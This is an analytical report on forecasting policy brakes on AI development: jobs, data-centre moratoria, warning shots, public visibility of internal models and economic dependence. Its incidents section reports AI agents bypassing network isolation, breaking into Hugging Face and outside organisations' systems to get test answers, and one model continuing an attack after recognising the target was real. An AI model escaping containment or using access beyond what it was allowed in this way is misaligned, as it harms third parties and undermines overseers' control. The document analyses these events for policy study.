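Restricting data centres would also eliminate jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with them is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. The two figures measure different things, and the building work ends when the data centre opens. Still, a governor who stops construction to protect people from AI would put builders out of work immediately in the hope of saving office jobs later.

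### What politicians can do for workers

Most of the obvious responses to job losses do not slow AI development. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, separates compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income, from attempts to shape the technology itself. It notes that citizens have preferences about the pace and direction of technological change as well as who should pay for the losses. The study leaves open whether political parties will take up those preferences.

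American politicians have not settled on a response. Mamo admitted that there was no robust set of policies yet, and suggested training and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs. Such rules would be hard to enforce because it is hard to prove that AI caused a dismissal. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, doubted that a basic income would be large enough. He called for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release, the only one of these ideas that would let the government delay a new model.

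Limits on the use of AI could slow its development indirectly. If Leicht is right that investors will insist on widespread use, a law that kept AI out of certain jobs would reduce the money available for the next model. The size of the reduction would depend on where AI companies get their revenue. A rule that protected teachers or nurses would cost them little if most of their income came from programming. Funding would also take time to fall, since companies have already raised or committed much of what they plan to spend over the next year or two.

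### How a limit on data centres would reach a forecast

Data-centre limits act more directly, because they restrict compute, one of the main inputs to the AI Futures Model.

The restrictions so far have been small compared with the industry. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers, found that this opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure and equipment exceeds $1 trillion in 2026. But Hashim reports that after the midterms, Goldman told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity.

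The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much moratoria could slow AI progress. Cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply physical compute by 3.75 a year, so a company with 1 unit now would have 3.75 units a year later. If moratoria blocked 45% of the 2.75 extra units, it would have about 2.5. Algorithms would still become three times as efficient, so effective compute would grow about 7.5-fold instead of 11.25-fold. Assuming again that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would run at ln 7.5/ln 11.25, or 83%, of its former speed. One year of this would delay AGI by about two months, or by between three and four if the chip shortage slowed algorithmic progress in the same proportion.

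Several things would shorten the delay. Newton pointed out that companies can move data centres to other states or countries. They can also give a larger share of their existing chips to research, which would leave customers with most of the shortage. When a short moratorium ends, the delayed sites open and companies make up some of the lost ground. Investors do not seem to expect a severe shortage. Revell reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) that analysts still expect strong spending on AI in 2027.

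A ban on new construction also doesn't stop work on sites that companies are already building. If these take two years to complete, a lasting moratorium that began today would not affect compute until 2028 or 2029. In the fast world, that leaves only one year before AGI, and a brake of this strength would delay it by about two and a half months. In the slow world, the brake would apply for ten of the twelve years and delay AGI by about two years.

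## Accidents and incidents as triggers

Accidents are a more plausible trigger than unemployment for policies that quickly slow AI development, because news of an accident can reach every legislator on the same day, while unemployment changes over months or years. But most accidents lead only to repairs, a lawsuit or nothing, so forecasters need a way to tell which ones might lead to such policies.

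A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that changes what people believe about later, stronger systems. The amount of damage matters less than what people can infer from the event. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that companies will lose control of stronger models. An incident that is three times as likely if they will lose control as if they won't should raise that estimate to 43%. If the incident is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20%, however much harm the incident did.

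When a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer, people notice the harm but treat it as a software fault, and they can treat much worse harms the same way. The virus in Hobbhahn's story is a disaster, but it is forgotten and never becomes a warning shot. An event can also be a warning shot to some people and an ordinary failure to others. In 2026, even the companies responsible for a series of incidents described them differently.

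### Agents that left their test environments

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut off many of the agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. In July, during a very difficult test of hacking skill, agents looking for the test's answers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data.

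According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour late that month, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The agents got into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

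Anthropic then began a review of its own records on 23 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed. In August it found a fourth case, which it dates to January.

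OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Anthropic considered its first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Claude connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it was not. This explanation is also more comfortable for Anthropic, and it does not fully account for one case, in which an older model recognised that its target was real and continued the attack.

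The trigger variable should count only disclosed incidents. The January case had no political effect for seven months because nobody knew about it.

### Two measures that came first

The American government had acted twice before OpenAI's announcement. One of these actions was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, seven weeks before the announcement. A forecaster who dated the incident from the agents' first message on 12 May would wrongly count the order as a response to the incident.

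The 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is better explained as a response to AI capability. It came eight weeks after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, and *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* suggests that the announcement may have prompted it. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft went further. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected.

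The other measure was compulsory. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in mid-June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. The order, which cited national security, restricted use of the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

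### What followed the disclosure

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

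At least part of the bill probably predates the announcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that in late June Moran had introduced a related bill on incident reporting. Congressman Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites two reasons for the kill switch bill, the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, which had forced the government to fall back on an export law.

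The bill might not apply to the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned another kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on two other Senate AI bills.

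On 28 July, a week after the announcement, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

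The letter is about AI that automates AI development, and not obviously about the breach. Anthropic had raised automated AI development on 4 June, when it called for a coordinated way to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the letter as the result of several months of announcements, starting with Mythos in April. But the breach affected at least one important supporter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. Company leaders made more detailed proposals for pacing in the autumn.

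The European Commission took longer to respond but already had a law to enforce. Its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act began on 2 August, after the incidents. By 14 October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and lawyers question whether the Act covers incidents during tests.

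| Measure | Date in 2026 | Time after 21 July | Binding? | Slowed development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | 7 weeks before | No | No |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mid-June | 5 weeks before | Yes | No clear effect, restricted access only |
| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 23 July | 2 days | Not yet law | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 28 July | 1 week | No | No |
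| OpenAI pauses some training | By 30 July | Under 10 days | No | Yes, by weeks |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Summer | Weeks | No | Yes, by weeks |
| European Commission's questions | By 14 October | Up to 12 weeks | Under existing law | No |
| European investigations (reported plan) | December or January | 5 to 6 months | Would be | Not yet |

The disclosure drew considerable and lasting attention and several proposals, but as of early December it had not produced a new American law. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes renewed calls for a kill switch in November, amid worry about rogue agents and a run of computer outages at airlines, banks and other services. The administration had investigated the outages and concluded they were not linked. After one warning shot, people may react more strongly to later accidents, including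 some that AI did not cause.

### How much development slowed

The only measurable delays were the companies' own pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OODA Loop reports that most of the work had resumed by the time Anthropic described the pause.

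Neither company's account mentions a government demand, so government policy probably did not cause these pauses. The incident was not the only reason for them either, because OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down in August even if its agents had never reached Hugging Face.

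A complete two-week stop would delay a company by two weeks, or 1.3% of the three years to AGI in the fast world. OpenAI's pause was less than a complete stop, because smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also added permanent monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. This overhead does not apply to all of a company's compute, but if it did, and effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year as in the earlier estimate, it would cause a one-time delay of ln 1.2/ln 11.25 years, or about four weeks.

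A company's pause would delay AGI only if that company was in the lead or its rivals paused too. In November, METR still estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, so Anthropic's pause does not seem to have had a lasting effect, although the estimate is rough and could easily miss a delay of a few weeks.

### Three Mile Island and nuclear construction

The best-known example of an accident that supposedly stopped a technology is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years afterwards.

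US reactor orders had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973 and only about a dozen from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while interest rates and construction costs were rising. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, point out that utilities had also cancelled many reactors before 1979, and argue that people exaggerate the accident's role.

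After the Three Mile Island meltdown in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences and did not grant the next full-power licence until August 1980, 17 months later. It could act quickly because every plant already needed its permission to operate. New safety requirements also made unfinished plants more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs were already climbing for American reactors begun in the late 1960s and were much higher for those still under construction in 1979.

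The licensing pause was clearly a response to the accident, but it was temporary, and the Commission licensed more than 40 reactors over the rest of the 1980s. The long halt in orders began before the accident, though the accident probably made a recovery less likely. Looking only at orders after 1979 would make the accident seem responsible for the whole decline.

### Thalidomide and drug law

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had not approved it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Congress still passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, which required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

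The bill predated the scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about prices, and introduced the bill in 1961. The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in West Germany that November, but a Senate committee still weakened the bill in June 1962. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July, and President Kennedy signed a stronger version of the bill 87 days later. As with the AI incidents, Congress reacted when the public learned of the danger, which was after the harm had occurred.

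The scandal also had little to do with the law's most important requirement, proof that drugs work. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and American law already covered safety. Carpenter (2010) argues in *Reputation and Power* that FDA officials had been judging drugs' effectiveness since the 1950s, before Congress told them to. The accident sped up and strengthened a change that was already under way, and legislators used the bill they had. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similarly loose connection to the Hugging Face breach.

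Unlike the AI measures so far, this law seems to have slowed innovation considerably. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, and attributed most of the fall to the amendments. However, introductions had begun to drop before 1962, and some of the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

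*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) dealt with that problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar science but looser rules. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same decline as Britain without its stricter regulation, that regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold fall in the simple before-and-after comparison.

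### Whether incidents cause the response

More capable AI causes more serious incidents and also worries politicians directly, so political responses will tend to follow incidents even if no politician cares about the incidents.

Suppose AI capability is low in half of all years and high in the other half. In a low-capability year, there is a 10% chance of a serious incident and a 5% chance of a new law. In a high-capability year, those chances are 80% and 40%. Within each kind of year, a law is equally likely with or without an incident. Across all years, however, a law passes in 36% of years with an incident and 11% of years without one. A forecaster who ignored capability would conclude that incidents triple the chance of a law, although in this example they have no effect on it.

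One way around this is to look at a short period. Capability barely changes in a week, so it cannot explain why Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic also gave the announcement as the reason. This is the clearest case of cause and effect in 2026. The timing of the Kill Switch Act is also hard to explain without the breach. But looking at a short period doesn't show whether Lieu and Moran would have introduced much the same bill in September, and Moran's earlier bill suggests they might have.

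The letter is a more doubtful case because its subject was already under discussion. The European questions are clearly a response, since they are directly about the incidents, though the Commission could ask them only because the law already existed. The executive order and the order on Anthropic's models show that the American government could act without a public incident. The only binding American measure in the table was a reaction to a model's capabilities.

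The British comparison has no good equivalent for frontier AI. The leading companies sell the same models in many countries, and news of an incident reaches all of them at once, so no country can serve as a control. Comparing similar incidents that companies disclosed at different times might work better, but so far there are only a few such incidents.

### Whether a warning shot comes early enough

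Even if an incident only speeds up a law, it can determine whether the law takes effect before AGI. In the fast world, a response that began halfway to AGI with a two-year lag took effect half a year after AGI. If an incident at the halfway point cut the lag to one year, the law would take effect half a year before AGI.

But the accident also has to happen in time. If the cumulative hazard of warning shots between now and AGI is 2, meaning two are expected, the chance of at least one is 86% in both worlds. With a two-year lag, though, a warning shot helps only if it comes in the first third of the way to AGI in the fast world, or the first five sixths in the slow one. The table gives the chance of at least one within that period, first assuming that the hazard per unit of capability is constant and then that it rises in proportion to capability.

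| Hazard of a warning shot | Fast world, 2-year lag | Fast world, 6-month lag | Slow world, 2-year lag | Slow world, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 49% | 81% | 81% | 85% |
| Rises with capability | 20% | 75% | 75% | 84% |

The lower row is probably more realistic, because weak agents could not have broken into Hugging Face. If so, the most convincing accidents will tend to come when little time is left. A six-month lag is plausible if the legal work is already done, since the 1962 law came 87 days after Kelsey's story. If legislators start drafting only after the accident, the lag could be closer to the European AI Act's 51 months, which is far too long for the fast world.

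## What the public can see of frontier AI

Accidents and AI progress can alarm people only if they hear about them. People respond to what they think AI can do, which may be much less than it can actually do. Every model of backlash therefore depends on public awareness. A forecaster who ties the hazard of a brake to capability *C* assumes that voters and officials know *C*, when they may know only an older, lower value.

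The visibility gap is the difference between what the most advanced internal AI systems can do and what the public or the government knows they can do. It is probably widest for the public, who learn about AI from released products and the news. Elected officials use the same products but can also hold hearings and ask for briefings. Security agencies see the most, partly because the June executive order invites developers to show them models with advanced hacking abilities before release.

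The other two audiences learn what the agencies know late and in fragments. On 11 June Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said publicly that he had heard from the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", presumably in a test. The same month, intelligence agencies issued a joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the warning as giving a timeline of months, not years, but notes that it did not refer to any particular AI company.

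Ways of restricting AI differ in how many people must first recognize what it can do. The order that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed only a few well-informed officials, whereas a ballot measure needs thousands of voters who have noticed AI's capabilities. A forecast that uses a single figure for perceived capability will therefore tend to predict executive action too late or popular action too early.

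### What widens the gap

The public sees little of some frontier AI mainly because of internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. When a model is released, users report problems, researchers test it and journalists write about it. The public learns about an internal model only if the company chooses to disclose something. By contrast, nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial results before they can sell a drug.

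According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

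The gap also widens when AI improves at things ordinary users never ask it to do. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may notice little difference between two models, even if one is much better at designing AI experiments. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human working day. Benchmarks do not fill the gap, because most test software engineering rather than the ability to choose research ideas, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may leave out weak results.

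Companies also hold information back for security reasons. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricted access can mislead even specialists. Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to tests of an early internal version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other people rely on rumour. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes AI news accounts spreading one analyst's theory that Anthropic was already using an unannounced Mythos 2 to train Mythos 3.

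### How long models stay internal

Companies rarely say when they began using a model, so the evidence consists of a few dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it 195 days later. In early 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had trained a version of its Sonnet model 9 to 12 months earlier, which implies a delay of two to nine months, depending on which version he meant. For Fable 5, the delay was 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June 2026. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has said it used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of development.

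These dates do not show that companies are keeping models internal for longer, but the public misses more during a delay of the same length when progress is faster. If METR is right that Anthropic now advances at about twice its historical rate, the public misses as much progress in 105 days as it used to miss in 210, slightly more than it missed while waiting for GPT-4.

The delay also benefits the company. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said Astra was probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before general release and had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

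### What a six-month delay hides

Suppose the public always sees AI as it was six months ago. In the steady case, capability rises by 10 points every six months. In the accelerating case, the pace doubles every six months, so capability rises by 10 points, then 20, 40 and 80.

| Time from start | Steady: actual | Steady: visible | Steady: unseen | Accelerating: actual | Accelerating: visible | Accelerating: unseen |
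|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 18 months | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 years | 40 | 30 | 10 | 150 | 70 | 80 |

With steady growth, the unseen part stays at 10 points and becomes a smaller share of the total. With acceleration, the unseen part doubles every six months and is always more than half of all progress since the start. If AGI corresponds to 150 points, the accelerating company reaches it after two years, when the public still thinks AI is less than halfway to AGI. A backlash that begins when people see AI pass the halfway point would start about 11 days after AGI.

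Six-monthly doubling is an assumption, and METR's estimate amounts to a single doubling. Even without acceleration, though, the delay adds to the response lag. If people see each level of capability *V* years late, the condition for a timely brake becomes

(1 − *C*\*) × *T* > *L* + *V*

With a two-year lag, a six-month delay in what people see lowers the highest workable threshold from 0.33 to 0.17 in the fast world, but only from 0.83 to 0.79 in the slow one.

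### Whether hidden progress can last

If Leicht is right that investors will insist on widespread use, companies cannot hide their best work for long. The companies will soon be asking investors for sums equal to a sizeable part of a large country's GDP, and Leicht doubts that secret cyberwarfare programmes would justify that much investment.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects AI companies to become less willing to release their models as AI begins to speed up its own development. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help AI research, including safeguards, legal checks and training for tasks such as slide design. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less reason to do this work for a little more revenue now. It might also fear that each release will provoke the public or the government, while secret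 research will not.

If companies do hide models because they fear a backlash, the gap between what they have built and what the public can see depends on how strongly they expect the public to react. As people became more willing to act on visible AI progress, companies would show them less of it, which would weaken the trigger for a backlash.

Leicht's argument implies that, near AGI, strong models will keep reaching customers, since each larger round of investment needs new evidence. Patel predicts that the leading companies will stop releasing anything close to what they use themselves. The release of GPT-6 Astra supports Leicht's argument so far. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model, though first to a limited set of organisations, even though its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might mark the arrival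 of AGI. A better test will be whether customers ever get the research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Both could be partly right. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping frontier models inside the companies and selling access through products for business, science or mathematics. Investors would get their revenue, and the public would see useful results without being able to test the model behind them. Leicht's argument shows that companies need customers, but it doesn't quite show that those customers will use the best model directly.

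### Incident reports that go to officials

Laws can narrow the gap by making companies report what happens internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

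The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably have to meet the deception test to count.

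A company also cannot report what it has not recognised. If OpenAI had understood in late May what its agents were doing, a 15-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, about five weeks before the public announcement.

Most of this information goes to officials. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries on internal use. The law requires a public report on each new frontier model only when the developer makes the model available to others, so developers don't have to publish one for a model they keep inside the company.

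New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Large developers will send summaries on internal use every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office will also publish annual reports, which may give the public some information after a delay of up to a year. Kwon and Casper find that neither state requires the underlying test data or has an independent way to verify what companies submit.

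Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a few benchmark scores for their internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a major update, along with a broad account of how these models differ from public ones. Regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. The researchers acknowledge that publishing too much could increase the pressure on companies to race, since a company that saw a rival shift computing power to internal research might do the same.

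### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, so they do not have to rely on what a company decides to report. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Close access can also reveal problems a company has missed, as when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

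Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A forecaster would most like to know the abilities of an unreleased model, which are also an obvious candidate for redaction.

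Both arrangements are voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law that requires evaluators at every frontier company. His proposal would also make companies disclose serious incidents publicly, so voters could read about them, whereas California's reports are confidential.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 the three audiences learned of a discovery at different times and in different detail. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately testing unreleased models "in recent months", had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

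The public learned of the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on 2 December, from two notices that were hard to reconcile. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The warnings unsettled markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and officials coordinated statements on 5 December to calm people.

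In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the findings were theirs and said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had good reason to do so, since the details could help attackers before defenders have switched to newer encryption. But without the dates, outsiders cannot work out how long after the discoveries the public learned of them.

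In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described less dangerous discoveries in detail. It explained how Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on two algorithms, but these attacks did not affect systems in use. If companies publish harmless findings in full and dangerous ones only in outline, the public will have the least detail about the abilities that matter most.

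The outline alone may still provoke a reaction. Anyone who read the statement learned that unreleased models can find flaws in widely used encryption, and could object to that without knowing which flaws. But they cannot judge how serious the problem is, so their response may be too strong or too weak. Readers also cannot tell from the statement whether anyone in Congress knew before the public did.

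### Letting the public go first

Companies usually use a model for months before anyone else sees it, but a rule about research could reverse that order. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Besides slowing research, this would probably create what the group calls a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public uses a model before it speeds up the development of the next one. A company that had to wait nine months to use a model for research would have a strong reason to sell access in the meantime.

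Shorter waiting periods would not have this effect unless companies also released models faster. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Patel wants 90 days of public release before any research use. The table assumes a model reaches the public 105 days after training, roughly as Fable 5 did.

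| Rule | Research use may begin | Compared with public release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Day 14 | 91 days before |
| Amodei's proposal | Day 60 to 90 | 15 to 45 days before |
| Patel's proposal | Day 195 | 90 days after |
| Nine-month rule | About day 274 | About 169 days after |

The nine-month rule gives the public the longest head start here, but it does not require a company to release anything, so a company could keep a model to itself for nine months and then use it for research. Patel's version closes that loophole. He argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor.

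Neither rule guarantees that people will see the abilities that matter. Patel would let public models refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use them for it, but then ordinary users could not find out how good the models are at it. The nine-month rule also depends on auditors being able to tell whether an AI's work inside a company counts as research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

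## Economic dependence on AI as a force against brakes

When people see more of what AI can do, some become alarmed, but others start using it, investing in it or working for the companies that build it. The second group has a reason to oppose policies that would slow AI. As AI advances, the political pressure to slow it and the economic cost of doing so may therefore both rise.

Dependence is the extent to which jobs, investment, public revenue and government functions rely on continued AI progress. It can work against a brake through four channels:

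- investment and share prices, because a brake could reduce economic growth and household wealth
- users and firms, who would object to losing AI services they rely on
- lobbying, because a richer industry can spend more on politics
- governments' own use, because officials who need AI for defence or administration have less reason to restrict it

Dependence can change the timing of a brake as well as its probability. Suppose the hazard of a brake is 2*C* per unit of capability, with *C* again running from 0 to 1. The cumulative hazard is 1, so the chance of a brake before AGI is 63%. Now suppose dependence, *D*, reduces the hazard to 2*C* × (1 − *D*). If dependence rises as fast as capability (*D* = *C*), the chance falls to 28%, and the hazard peaks halfway to AGI and falls to zero at AGI. If dependence rises half as fast, the chance is 49% and the hazard keeps rising until AGI.

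### The race between learning and lobbying

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, applied a similar idea to AI in a 2025 chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The chapter, *Regulating AI* (not the study of state AI committees with the same title mentioned earlier), has two main players: a policymaker who wants to serve the public but also needs votes, and an AI industry that wants favourable rules.

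In Callander's account, the policymaker starts with the power to regulate but does not know which rules would be best. The policymaker learns from the results as companies use the technology, and learns faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, which it can use to block or shape rules. By the time the policymaker knows which rules would be best, it may be too late to impose them. An earlier model by the economist Joshua Gans treated AI adoption as either reversible or irreversible, whereas in Callander's account the power to reverse it declines as the industry grows.

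The chapter makes this argument in words, but a simple inequality captures it. Let *N*₁ be the size of the industry when the policymaker has learned enough to regulate, and *N*₂ the size at which the industry can stop any rule. If the industry grows by a factor *g* each year and a law takes *L* years, the policymaker wins only if

*N*₁ × *g*^*L* < *N*₂

With no lag, the speed of growth makes no difference, because faster growth brings both the knowledge and the opposition sooner. With a two-year lag, *N*₂ must be more than 4 times *N*₁ if the industry doubles every year, and more than 16 times *N*₁ if it doubles every six months. Dependence is therefore another reason why a slow legislature does worse when the industry grows quickly.

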